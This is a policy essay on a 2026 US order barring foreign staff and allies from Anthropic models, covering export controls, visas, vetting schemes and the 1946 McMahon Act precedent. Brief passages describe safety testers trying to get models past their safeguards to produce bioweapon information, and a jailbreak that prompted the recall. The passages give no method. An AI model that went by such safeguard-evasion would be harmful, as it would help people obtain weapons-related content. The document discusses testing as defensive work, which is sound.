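There is no public count of the foreign persons who work at frontier laboratories, so Just Security relies on data about the whole field. It cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, and MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked where AI researchers study and work. Kraus adds figures on elite researchers and start-ups, and Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*, gives immigration data on Anthropic.

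| Figure | Date | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% | July 2023 | Leading US-based AI researchers who were born or educated abroad (CSET) | Just Security |
| 38%, up from 29% five years earlier | 2024 | Authors at NeurIPS and other leading AI conferences whose undergraduate degree is from China (MacroPolo) | Just Security |
| 72% | Published 2026 | China-educated AI researchers who work at US institutions (MacroPolo) | Just Security |
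| About 72% | Published 2025 | Elite AI researchers whose undergraduate degree is from outside the US | Kraus |
| 60% | 2025 | US companies on Forbes's list of 50 promising AI start-ups with at least one immigrant co-founder | Kraus |
| 219 people | Fiscal years 2021–2026 | Workers approved for H-1B visas at Anthropic | Rahman |

The two 72 percent figures measure different things. The first presumably describes the researchers in MacroPolo's conference data, since it can't be true of everyone in China with a degree and a job in AI.

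None of these figures measures how many people a ban would exclude. The CSET estimate includes naturalized citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad, none of whom are foreign persons. The H-1B figure is closer to the legal category, but it covers approvals over six fiscal years, so it may include people who have since left or become permanent residents. It also omits foreign graduates on student visas and researchers on O-1 visas for extraordinary ability. A ban would probably exclude far fewer than 70 percent of a typical laboratory's researchers, but still enough to disrupt its work.

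The damage would also depend on who was excluded. Six of the eight researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, were born outside the United States. A laboratory may have only two or three people who understand a particular training system, and they would be much harder to replace than a salesperson.

Chinese researchers pose the hardest problem because they come from the country that worries the government most and are also the largest group of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. A ban on Chinese nationals alone would spare the British and Canadian staff whom the June order covered for no obvious reason. But it would still remove a large part of the talent, which China would welcome back. Just Security notes that Beijing recruits through programs such as Qiming, and that President Xi Jinping wants China to have an advantage in the competition for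 talent by 2035.

### The visa warning in Anthropic's filing

A ban on using a model can put a worker's visa at risk, even though it does not cancel the visa. If an engineer can no longer do her job, her employer may eventually have to let her go. An H-1B worker who loses her job currently has 60 days to find another employer or leave, and the administration has proposed ending that grace period.

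In an October 2026 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". It also warned that tighter immigration policy in general could make it harder to recruit and keep skilled staff.

Companies list every plausible danger in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that the government had planned anything. The risk is still an unusual one for an American company to describe. Anthropic had reasons to take it seriously because, within four months, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk and Commerce had barred its foreign staff from its own models.

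If officials used visas to punish a company for its politics, the security argument for exclusion would not apply, because they would be selecting people by employer rather than by risk of theft. Even the possibility could affect hiring, since a researcher with offers from two laboratories might reasonably choose the one on better terms with the White House.

US policy on skilled immigration has been unstable. A federal judge blocked the $100,000 fee that President Trump had imposed on certain H-1B petitions, and the administration then proposed a fee of $103,265 on some of them. It also suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a program that is a key step toward many employment-based green cards. The suspension matters for security as well as hiring, because a researcher who cannot get a green card remains a foreign person under export law.

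### What earlier exclusions did to American science

In the 1920s the United States introduced immigration quotas that sharply reduced arrivals from Eastern and Southern Europe. Supporters of the quotas mostly worried about low-skilled workers, but the quotas also kept out scientists. *Immigration, Science, and Invention* (Petra Moser and Shmuel San, 2020) estimates the effect from biographies and patent records. It compares fields in which scientists from those regions had been active before the quotas with other fields of American science.

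Moser and San estimate that the United States lost more than 1,100 scientists. Patenting by American scientists in the affected fields fell by about two-thirds relative to the other fields, which suggests that the Americans had been learning from the immigrants or relying on their work.

Applying that number to AI would be a mistake, because the quotas lasted for decades and kept people out of the country, while the June order lasted less than three weeks and left people in their jobs. The affected fields may also have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not capture. But the result is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory would lose only the output of the people it excluded.

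The China Initiative is closer in time and purpose. The Justice Department ran it from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter Chinese economic espionage, and it led to prosecutions of academics accused of hiding ties to China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 university scientists of Chinese descent in the United States near the end of the program. About 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and many were afraid to apply for federal grants. People who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer, and thinking about leaving is much easier than leaving. The survey also covered university scientists, who earn far less than researchers at frontier laboratories.

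In *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2022) studied life scientists' productivity after the National Institutes of Health began investigating researchers' foreign ties in 2018, a campaign that overlapped with the China Initiative. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The study can't fully separate the effect of the investigations from other strains on relations with China in those years, including the pandemic. It also covers mostly scientists who stayed, so it does not count the work lost when others left.

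Neither study measured how many thefts the government prevented, so they can't show that the program did more harm than good. But they show that a policy aimed at a small number of suspects can change the behavior of a much larger group. For AI, this creates another security problem, because researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. A famous example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who led China's missile program after the United States expelled him.

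Restrictions may also deter future researchers. Kraus cites a survey about a proposal to cap student visas at four years, which is shorter than most doctoral programs. Among international students who planned to earn a PhD and stay in the United States, 18 percent said they would definitely not have come under that rule, and another 31 percent said they probably would not have. Such answers tend to overstate what people will do. Some observers had expected international enrollment to drop steeply in 2025, but early government data suggested a milder effect.

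### The cost to safety testing

A nationality rule would exclude some of the people who check whether a model is dangerous. Before releasing a model, AI laboratories test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask it to design pathogen sequences, write laboratory protocols and plan how to acquire materials, and they try to get around its safeguards. Few people can do this well, and many of the best are from Canada, Britain and the European Union, according to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025).

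Existing law already makes it harder for foreign nationals to help test models for dangerous capabilities, because the results, such as a model's instructions for producing ricin, may be controlled technology. A license to share them can take a month or more, while competition pushes laboratories to finish testing within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the company's options as delaying the release, testing with Americans only, or risking a violation. Delaying the release costs money, and the test is worse if only Americans take part.

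Existing rules ease part of the problem. The Commerce Department lets companies share certain biological technology without a license with the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which cooperate to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Commerce and the State Department can also approve repeated transfers to named people over several years. But the State Department's exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents, so a British expert on weaponized anthrax may still need approval.

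The June order was harsher because it kept foreign testers at Anthropic from using either model, even to ask harmless questions. If some of those testers knew Fable's safeguards best, the order prolonged the danger it was meant to reduce.

In October 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House for something close to the opposite: general permission for AI companies to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licenses. It called export controls one of the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI has a commercial interest in faster approvals, but that doesn't affect whether export controls hinder safety testing.

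Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in these controls. A developer may be liable if its public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, so it has a reason to test the model carefully before release. That incentive is much less useful if the same law excludes the best testers.

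## Can labs screen by role and individual risk instead of nationality?

Laboratories can already do most of this screening. Companies that handle controlled technology have employed foreign nationals for decades under written rules on who may see what. An AI laboratory could similarly sort its staff by what each person can do with a model and by their ties abroad. This would probably cover more of the risk than a nationality ban, because it can include citizens and green-card holders. But laboratories would still need an export license where the law requires one, and the government has rarely checked how well companies do this kind of screening.

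The main proposal for AI laboratories comes from Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute, who published it in Just Security in July 2026, soon after Commerce lifted the June order. They want every frontier laboratory whose foreign employees might gain access to controlled information to adopt a technology control plan, with stricter vetting for more dangerous access. They also want the government to publish a vetting framework, so that laboratories don't have to guess the rules from letters sent to individual companies.

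### Adapting a technology control plan

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* list six elements of a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Each needs some adjustment for AI, and information security needs the most.

Khawam and Schnabel want AI laboratories to log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, because a model can generate controlled information for an engineer who never opens a restricted file. The access logs used in other industries, which show who opened which file, would miss this. Logs of these exchanges would deter misuse, help detect violations and provide records if the company reports a violation voluntarily.

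A log reveals a release only after it has happened. Blocking controlled answers in advance would be better, but the pair's earlier essay in Just Security says this is hard because an expert may need hours to decide whether one answer is controlled, and automated filters can't reliably make that judgment. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so good intentions are not a complete defense. The log also creates a new risk because it collects the model's most dangerous answers in one place. A foreign employee who reviews it could receive controlled technology, so the laboratory would have to choose reviewers as carefully as testers.

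Physical security matters less at an AI lab than in a chip factory, since most staff reach a model from a laptop. It still matters around the servers that hold the weights and in rooms where people run weapons-related tests. Keeping phones out of those rooms would be sensible, because two of the Silicon Valley engineers charged in February 2026 allegedly photographed screens, which a prompt log would not record.

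Management commitment means someone senior can delay a test while lawyers check it, even close to a release date. Training should teach staff to recognize an answer that may be controlled and not paste it into a team chat read by colleagues of several nationalities. For self-evaluation, the company would audit its own rules, for example by checking whether people who changed teams still have their old access.

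### Three levels of vetting

Khawam and Schnabel base their levels on the government's own practice of grading jobs by the damage the holder could do.

| Employees | Screening |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Immigration status, and a check against government lists of restricted people and organizations |
| People who query unreleased models or run chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber evaluations | A review of their contacts with countries of concern |
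| The few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, an assessment adapted from government clearances, and continuing checks |

The middle level could cover many more people than the proposal implies. If a laboratory's engineers use an unreleased model for everyday coding, most of the technical staff would need a contacts review. The laboratory could reduce that number by giving most engineers a version with safeguards on and reserving the unrestricted version for testers.

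The proposal is mainly about foreign employees, but the strictest checks make more sense if they also cover Americans in the same jobs, because a stolen copy of the weights is equally useful whatever the thief's nationality.

### The "substantive contacts" test

The contacts review comes from section 126.18 of the State Department's arms rules, ITAR. The section lets approved foreign companies share unclassified military items and data with employees who hold another country's nationality. It applies to companies abroad, so an American laboratory could use the same test but could not rely on the section for legal permission to share.

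Under the text in the eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, a company can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise, it must have its employees sign nondisclosure agreements and screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. These include

- regular travel to such a country, or a home there,
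- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals,
- business relationships with people from there, or pay from the country, and
- continued allegiance to it, or other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

Nationality alone does not bar anyone. But an employee who has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, is presumed to be a diversion risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the department's investigators on request.

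When the State Department adopted the contacts test, one commenter wanted to keep the old standard of nationality or place of birth, and cited the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) replied that all three were naturalized US citizens, so the change would not have affected their cases. It added that all three would have failed the contacts test, though that is easier to judge after a prosecution.

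### Borrowing from security clearances

For the most sensitive jobs, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting SEAD-4, the directive that federal agencies use to decide who may see classified information. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) contain 13 guidelines, covering subjects including foreign influence, debt, alcohol use and the handling of protected information. Officials weigh them together under the directive's "whole-person concept".

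Under the guideline on foreign influence, a relative abroad, such as a parent, becomes a concern if the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation. Officials consider which country the relative lives in and whether that country is known to target Americans for secrets. Deep and long-standing ties to the United States count in the person's favor. The directive also forbids discrimination by national origin.

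A laboratory could not copy all of this. The directive requires people to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States", which is an unsuitable requirement for a foreign national, such as a Canadian citizen on a work visa. Khawam and Schnabel pick out foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Foreign influence and financial vulnerability would transfer well because they concern whether someone can be pressured or bought, but foreign preference would not, since most people can be expected to have some preference for their own country.

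The directive also resolves any doubt in favor of national security, which means turning away some people who would never have stolen anything. That may be acceptable for the few people who can copy the weights, but it would be harmful if applied to everyone who queries an unreleased model. People refused a clearance can get some form of review, and a company that borrowed the criteria would have to decide whether to offer review too.

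### When a license is still needed

A trustworthy employee may still need a license, and her employer must keep her away from the controlled work while the application is pending.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one foreign person per application, and the bureau returns any that list more. Each application contains

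- copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorization,
- a letter explaining what technology she will receive and what she will do with it,
- a resume covering education, jobs, research, publications and military service, with any gaps explained, and
- the company's technology control plan.

The job description has to be precise, and "for research purposes" is not enough. This requirement suits a factory engineer better than an AI researcher whose project may change every few weeks. The form also has a field for the technology's number on the Commerce Control List. In November 2026, BIS removed the only entry written for model weights, so a laboratory that received another letter like Lutnick's would have no obvious number to give.

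BIS's stated policy is to approve a license application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. The employee must promise in writing not to pass the technology on without authorization, and the company must report each year on her job and immigration status. The license is valid only while her visa and work authorization are valid, so a visa problem can end her access to the technology.

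### How long licenses take

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives an average processing time of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025. The bureau notes that this is well within the 90-day statutory benchmark, despite a 43-day government shutdown. Processing was much faster in fiscal 2023, when the bureau took 38 days on average and approved 85 percent of nearly 38,000 applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

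Companies report longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56 percent of respondents said their reviews took more than 180 days on average. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and firms with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), only 30 percent of respondents thought BIS largely kept to its own procedures and timelines.

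These figures mostly cover goods and technology sent abroad, so they only roughly indicate how long a license for a foreign engineer in San Francisco would take. The latest separate statistics on deemed exports in the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of licensing analyses cover 2018 to 2022. Even a 62-day wait would be too long for a laboratory that has a few weeks to test a model before release.

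Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrow exception for this kind of testing. Approved organizations could work with foreign specialists from specified low-risk countries without a license for each case, if they screened staff, kept records for the government and accepted periodic audits. The exception would help a British anthrax expert but probably not a Chinese one.

### The hardest path

Chinese nationals get the least benefit from individual assessment. Some license exceptions let companies share controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers China. Older guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security made approval depend partly on whether licensing policy allowed the technology to go to the person's home country, a condition that an engineer with a spotless record can still fail.

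Reuters reported that the government approved 69.9 percent of license applications involving China in fiscal 2022, and that these applications took about 77 days, compared with about 40 for all cases. The approval rate probably makes the process look easier than it is because, as CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* notes, companies mostly don't apply when they expect a refusal.

Because of ITAR's policy of denial, even Khawam and Schnabel's plan may exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests by nationality alone.

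### California law and government intelligence

Most frontier laboratories have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act restricts background checks. An employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

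Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could do the sensitive part of the check itself, keep the information and give the laboratory only a recommendation. They also suggest that Congress could override the state's procedural rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Either would make the check easier but could make errors harder to correct. An employee with a copy of the report can point out that the investigator has confused her with someone of the same name. If the laboratory receives only a recommendation, neither she nor her employer can spot the mistake.

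Laboratories also lack access to government intelligence. A private investigator can find a second job or a company registration in Shanghai, but not an intercepted message from a foreign intelligence officer. Agencies are reluctant to share such material because sharing it can expose their sources.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, a week before the Anthropic letter, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting personnel, along with threat intelligence and joint security exercises.

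The agencies had 120 days, until October 3. They could have met that deadline without vetting anyone, because vetting is an optional part of the partnerships. The memorandum does not require them to publish what they agreed, and it gives companies no right to demand help. In July, Khawam and Schnabel still described vetting assistance as a possible result of the memorandum. The offer is therefore good evidence that the administration saw an alternative to exclusion, but weak evidence that laboratories can rely on one.

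### When "contacts" stands in for ancestry

Almost every engineer who grew up in China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, such as her parents. A company that applied the contacts test mechanically would therefore exclude nearly all of its Chinese staff. Individual vetting done badly could be worse than a ban in this respect, because it could also exclude Chinese Americans, whom a rule against foreign persons would not affect.

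In 2011, the State Department said that it did not intend to deny access solely because of family relationships that posed no risk of diversion, and that travel to a restricted country was not automatically disqualifying. It would look more closely at relatives who work for the foreign government. A laboratory could follow the same approach by asking everyone in a given job the same questions and recording why a particular contact creates a risk. It could also compare refusal rates by national origin, because a test that nearly everyone born in one country failed would in effect be a nationality ban.

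### Spies whom vetting would miss

A check at hiring would probably have cleared both Yuanjun Tang, the dissident who later spied for Beijing, and Linwei Ding, who joined Google years before he took its files. Repeated checks during employment would have been more likely to catch Ding.

To guard against someone like Tang, the laboratory needs protections that don't depend on judging character, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights. A nationality ban has the advantage that it would have stopped Tang if he was still a foreign person, but limits on copying would protect the weights from a recruited American as well.

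### Who checks the laboratory?

The government has already relied on companies' own controls for a technology central to AI. When it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it did not require licenses to share the related technology with Chinese nationals inside the United States. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) reports that the agencies had concluded such a requirement could damage American companies' innovation and technological lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it relied partly on companies' internal processes for tracking foreign nationals' access. Companies had reason to be careful because a leak could ruin them or lead to prosecution.

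This is a strong precedent for Khawam and Schnabel's approach, but it also shows the main weakness, because BIS did not assess whether the companies' processes worked. The inspector general's office warned that China's military might benefit and suggested a plan to reduce the risk. BIS declined, apparently because it considered company controls and its own outreach sufficient, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. In its follow-up report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) did not object to the exemption, but it repeated the recommendation because BIS still had no program to check the controls.

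An AI laboratory would have similar reasons to protect its weights, but it would also be under pressure to release models quickly and keep scarce researchers happy. Outside audits would make its plan much easier to trust, and officials could examine them before deciding that all its foreign staff must stop work.

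## What happened when the United States cut off its allies, in 1946 and in 2026?

In 1946 Congress stopped the US government from sharing nuclear information with Britain, which had helped build the atomic bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and full cooperation returned only in 1958. In June 2026 an order from Howard Lutnick cut off Britain and every other US ally from two AI models. The administration refused Britain an exemption, but the cutoff lasted less than three weeks.

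Within days of the order, The Economist compared it to the 1946 law in *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models*. The comparison is useful because historians know the result of the earlier cutoff, which gives some support to each side. The law probably slowed Britain's work on the bomb and may have protected some later American research. But it did not stop Britain from getting the bomb, and it came too late to keep the wartime design from the Soviet Union.

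### What Britain brought to the bomb

Britain was ahead at first. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two European émigrés at Birmingham University, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely efficient explosive. A committee of senior scientists set out the steps to a bomb in July 1941. Prime Minister Winston Churchill had accepted its plan by September, making Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, according to Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

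President Franklin Roosevelt then proposed a joint project. The British, who thought they had the better science, were unenthusiastic. Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell had already warned him against depending on the Americans. Cherwell said that however much he trusted his neighbor, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

Within a year the positions had reversed. The American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join them.

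### The agreements at Quebec and Hyde Park

Churchill and Roosevelt settled the dispute at Quebec in August 1943. They agreed that the two countries would pool their work and tell no third party about it, and that neither would use the bomb against an enemy without the other's consent. British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project, including its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

In 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full military and civilian collaboration would continue after the war "until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the agreement, and it had no effect after his death.

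Cooperation was failing before Congress acted. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that their scientific exchanges would continue. President Harry Truman soon abandoned those terms after his secretary of state and the general who ran the Manhattan Project opposed them.

### How the McMahon Act ended the sharing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is often called the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon, who introduced it. Its main purpose was to move the nuclear program from the army to a civilian commission. The original bill allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries.

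In February 1946, while the bill was before Congress, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the Manhattan Project's Montreal laboratory. The news helped those who wanted tighter secrecy. Legislators renamed section 10 of the bill from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". By the time Truman signed the law in August, it covered civilian as well as military nuclear information, and passing that information on could carry the death penalty. Congress made no exception for Britain or Canada.

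Legislators seem to have voted for the 1946 law without knowing what Roosevelt had promised Britain. Brown describes the Quebec Agreement as one of two "awkward skeletons" that the administration had to disclose to Congress's atomic energy committee in 1947, after the law had passed. People often claim that Congress would have spared Britain if it had known about the wartime agreements, but the record supports only the claim that it didn't know, not that it would have voted differently.

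Congress might well have passed much the same law in 1946 even if it had seen the agreements with Britain. Learning of them in 1947 did not make its members more generous. Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb, and it was receiving half the uranium shipped from the Congo while the American program ran short. The administration set about ending the veto and getting more of the uranium.

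### From the cutoff to the agreement of 1958

British officials began contingency plans for making plutonium in September 1945, almost a year before the act. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly approved a weapons program. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly".

The cutoff was never quite total. After months of talks, Britain gave up its veto and let the United States have more uranium in return for some technical information. When the Soviet Union exploded a bomb in 1949, Britain pressed for complete collaboration. In February 1950, the authorities exposed Klaus Fuchs, the head of theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research center, as a Soviet spy. Secretary of State Dean Acheson wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time".

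Britain tested a plutonium bomb in October 1952. In 1954, Churchill recommended that Britain follow the United States and the Soviet Union in building a hydrogen bomb. President Dwight Eisenhower thought the 1946 law restricted allies unreasonably, but his early efforts to loosen it brought Britain few practical benefits.

The Soviet Sputnik satellite changed American opinion in October 1957 by showing that Soviet missiles were ahead. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower suggesting that the two countries pool their efforts, and in November Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. The next summer Congress amended the law, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange nuclear weapons information.

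The amendment let the United States share weapons design information only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. In 1958 only Britain met this condition, and it would not have done so if it had accepted the cutoff and built no atomic weapons.

### Did the cutoff delay Britain or drive it to build a bomb?

The act probably delayed Britain, whose engineers had to repeat work the Americans had already done. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because Britain was also close to bankruptcy. Britain tested its first bomb less than six years after ministers decided to build one.

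Britain had decided to acquire a bomb in 1941 and was planning plutonium production before McMahon's bill existed, so the popular story that the act caused the British program is too simple. Brown attributes the program to the Soviet threat, British distrust of the United States, and the wish to remain a great power. The act deepened that distrust and strengthened the argument for self-reliance.

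Britain might have settled for less if it had been given better access. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he doubted that the country needed its own bombs and said it "should have the art rather than the article". Cherwell talked him out of this view by repeating an argument he had made ten years earlier, that Britain should not rely entirely on the Americans.

### Klaus Fuchs and the case for restriction

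The act could not protect the wartime design of the bomb, because Fuchs had given it to the Soviet Union in 1945. But his case is the best evidence for keeping allies out. He came to Los Alamos with the British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. If the Manhattan Project had excluded foreign scientists, he would not have worked there.

Britain had other security failures besides Fuchs. Bruno Pontecorvo, who worked with him at the British research center, disappeared to the Soviet Union in October 1950. Donald Maclean handled atomic energy affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948 and defected in 1951. If the United States had shared its postwar research freely with Britain, some of it would have passed through these men. The act may have protected later work, including early work on the hydrogen bomb. Sharing secrets with an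 ally also means relying on its vetting, and Britain's was poor in the 1940s.

Still, excluding foreigners would not have made Los Alamos secure. Two Americans, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also passed secrets from the laboratory to the Soviet Union. Fuchs's nationality was also a poor guide to his loyalties. He was a German refugee who had become a British citizen, and he spied for the Soviet Union because he was a committed communist.

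### Who lost access in June 2026

Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organizations in "more than 15 countries", including hospitals and power, water and communications companies, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. The European Union had just negotiated access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, and lost it within days. The Economist noted that the order applied even to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

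Americans lost access too, because Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. On that Friday, some National Security Agency analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

The immediate harm to allies was limited. Key pointed out in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Fable had been available for only a few days and that few organizations had Mythos. Allies also kept the earlier Mythos Preview, according to a later version of The Economist's *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026). The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals had been piloting the model that the order switched off, but any pilot of Fable 5 was at most three days old.

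It is less clear what happened to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. The Economist reported that it had been "locked out". Two days later, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested both models before their release and that the models were now unavailable worldwide, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of the debate. She did not say whether the institute had lost access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* later reported that the institute was still allowed to test Mythos 5 when the model was restricted to selected American organizations, but it did not make clear when this was.

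The institute probably lost access on June 12, since everyone else outside Anthropic did, but it may have regained access before other foreign bodies. One member of the Lords said the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before their launch. If so, the order shut out people who could have helped with the flaw that worried officials.

### Britain's request and the refusal

Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 member, would be "completely illogical", and that the government was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere (*Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited a source who gave Britain "zero chance" of special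 treatment and officials who expected any relaxation to apply worldwide. The EU was also lobbying for an exemption, according to Chandler's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (2026).

The government's reason makes sense if the danger was the broken safeguard. A jailbreak works just as well in London as in Moscow, so the answer is to repair the model before anyone uses it. Access could also be diverted to China or Russia through an exempt country. Some people in Britain accepted this reasoning, including a member of the Lords who said that the Americans had acted urgently on a security flaw with the legislation they had, and that there was "no sinister or hidden agenda".

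But the order exempted Americans, even though the broken safeguard was just as useful to them. City AM cited reports that the US had not meant to target Britain or Europe and had wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models completely while officials assessed them. That would explain the refusal, because exempting Britain would have defeated the purpose. It would also mean that the nationality rule was a way to force a recall, and that its effect on allies was unintended.

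A ban on foreigners also does not reliably stop hostile users. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told The Economist that hackers can buy American identities on the black market to get access to AI models. Exempting Britain would have made British identities worth buying too, but the loophole already existed.

### How a rule can exempt an ally

Export law has several ways to exempt allies. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sort countries into groups, and BIS can require licenses for some groups and not others. Under the deemed export rule, exempting Britain would also let a British engineer in San Francisco keep working. The State Department's arms rules (ITAR) have their own exemptions for a few close allies.

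| Way to exempt an ally | Who benefits | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting an EAR control to certain country groups | People and companies in the countries left out, and their nationals in the US | They may not pass the item on to a country that needs a license |
| EAR license exception for strategic trade | Recipients in more than 30 partner countries | The item must be eligible, and the recipient must first sign a statement accepting the rules |
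| ITAR exemption for Canada | Canadian authorities and registered Canadian people and companies | Mostly unclassified items for use in Canada, with a list of exclusions; dual nationals of countries such as China do not qualify |
| ITAR exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom | Approved users in those countries | The transfer must stay within the three countries, and the item must not be on the excluded list |
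| Naming organizations in a letter | The organizations on the list and, if the letter includes them, their foreign staff | Whatever the letter sets; Lutnick could change his list at any time |

The Australian and British exemption took effect in September 2024 as part of AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States. The Spectator Australia complained that the United States trusts such allies with its nuclear submarine technology but gave them "the same blackout as China" on a commercial chatbot. That is a fair complaint about priorities, but only a short list of approved people can receive submarine technology, while anyone could open a Fable account.

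None of the standing exemptions would have helped allies in June. The ITAR exemptions cover military items, and the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited allows almost no license exceptions. He would have had to write an exemption for allies into the letter itself, and his department had a model in the allied-country exception of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

Exempting all British nationals would not have restored service by itself, because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were British. Exempting named organizations was more practical, since a bank or a testing institute can check its own staff. Lutnick did this for Mythos 5 on June 26, ten days after the official had called exemptions illogical. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes his letter, which allowed access for "certain trusted partners". Chatham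 House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that all of them were American. A British engineer at one of those companies could use the model again before the British government's own experts had any published right to it.

An exemption removes a prohibition but does not oblige anyone to share. The AUKUS reforms eased some controls in 2024, but *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026) found that Australia and Britain still had no established way to use the US Energy Department's AI supercomputers. In December 2025, the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, all of them American.

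### The talks at the G7

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner on June 15, several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with American officials, mainly Lutnick. A diplomatic source told Rose and colleagues that the partners could be countries or companies. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who also attended, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, according to the German broadcaster DW.

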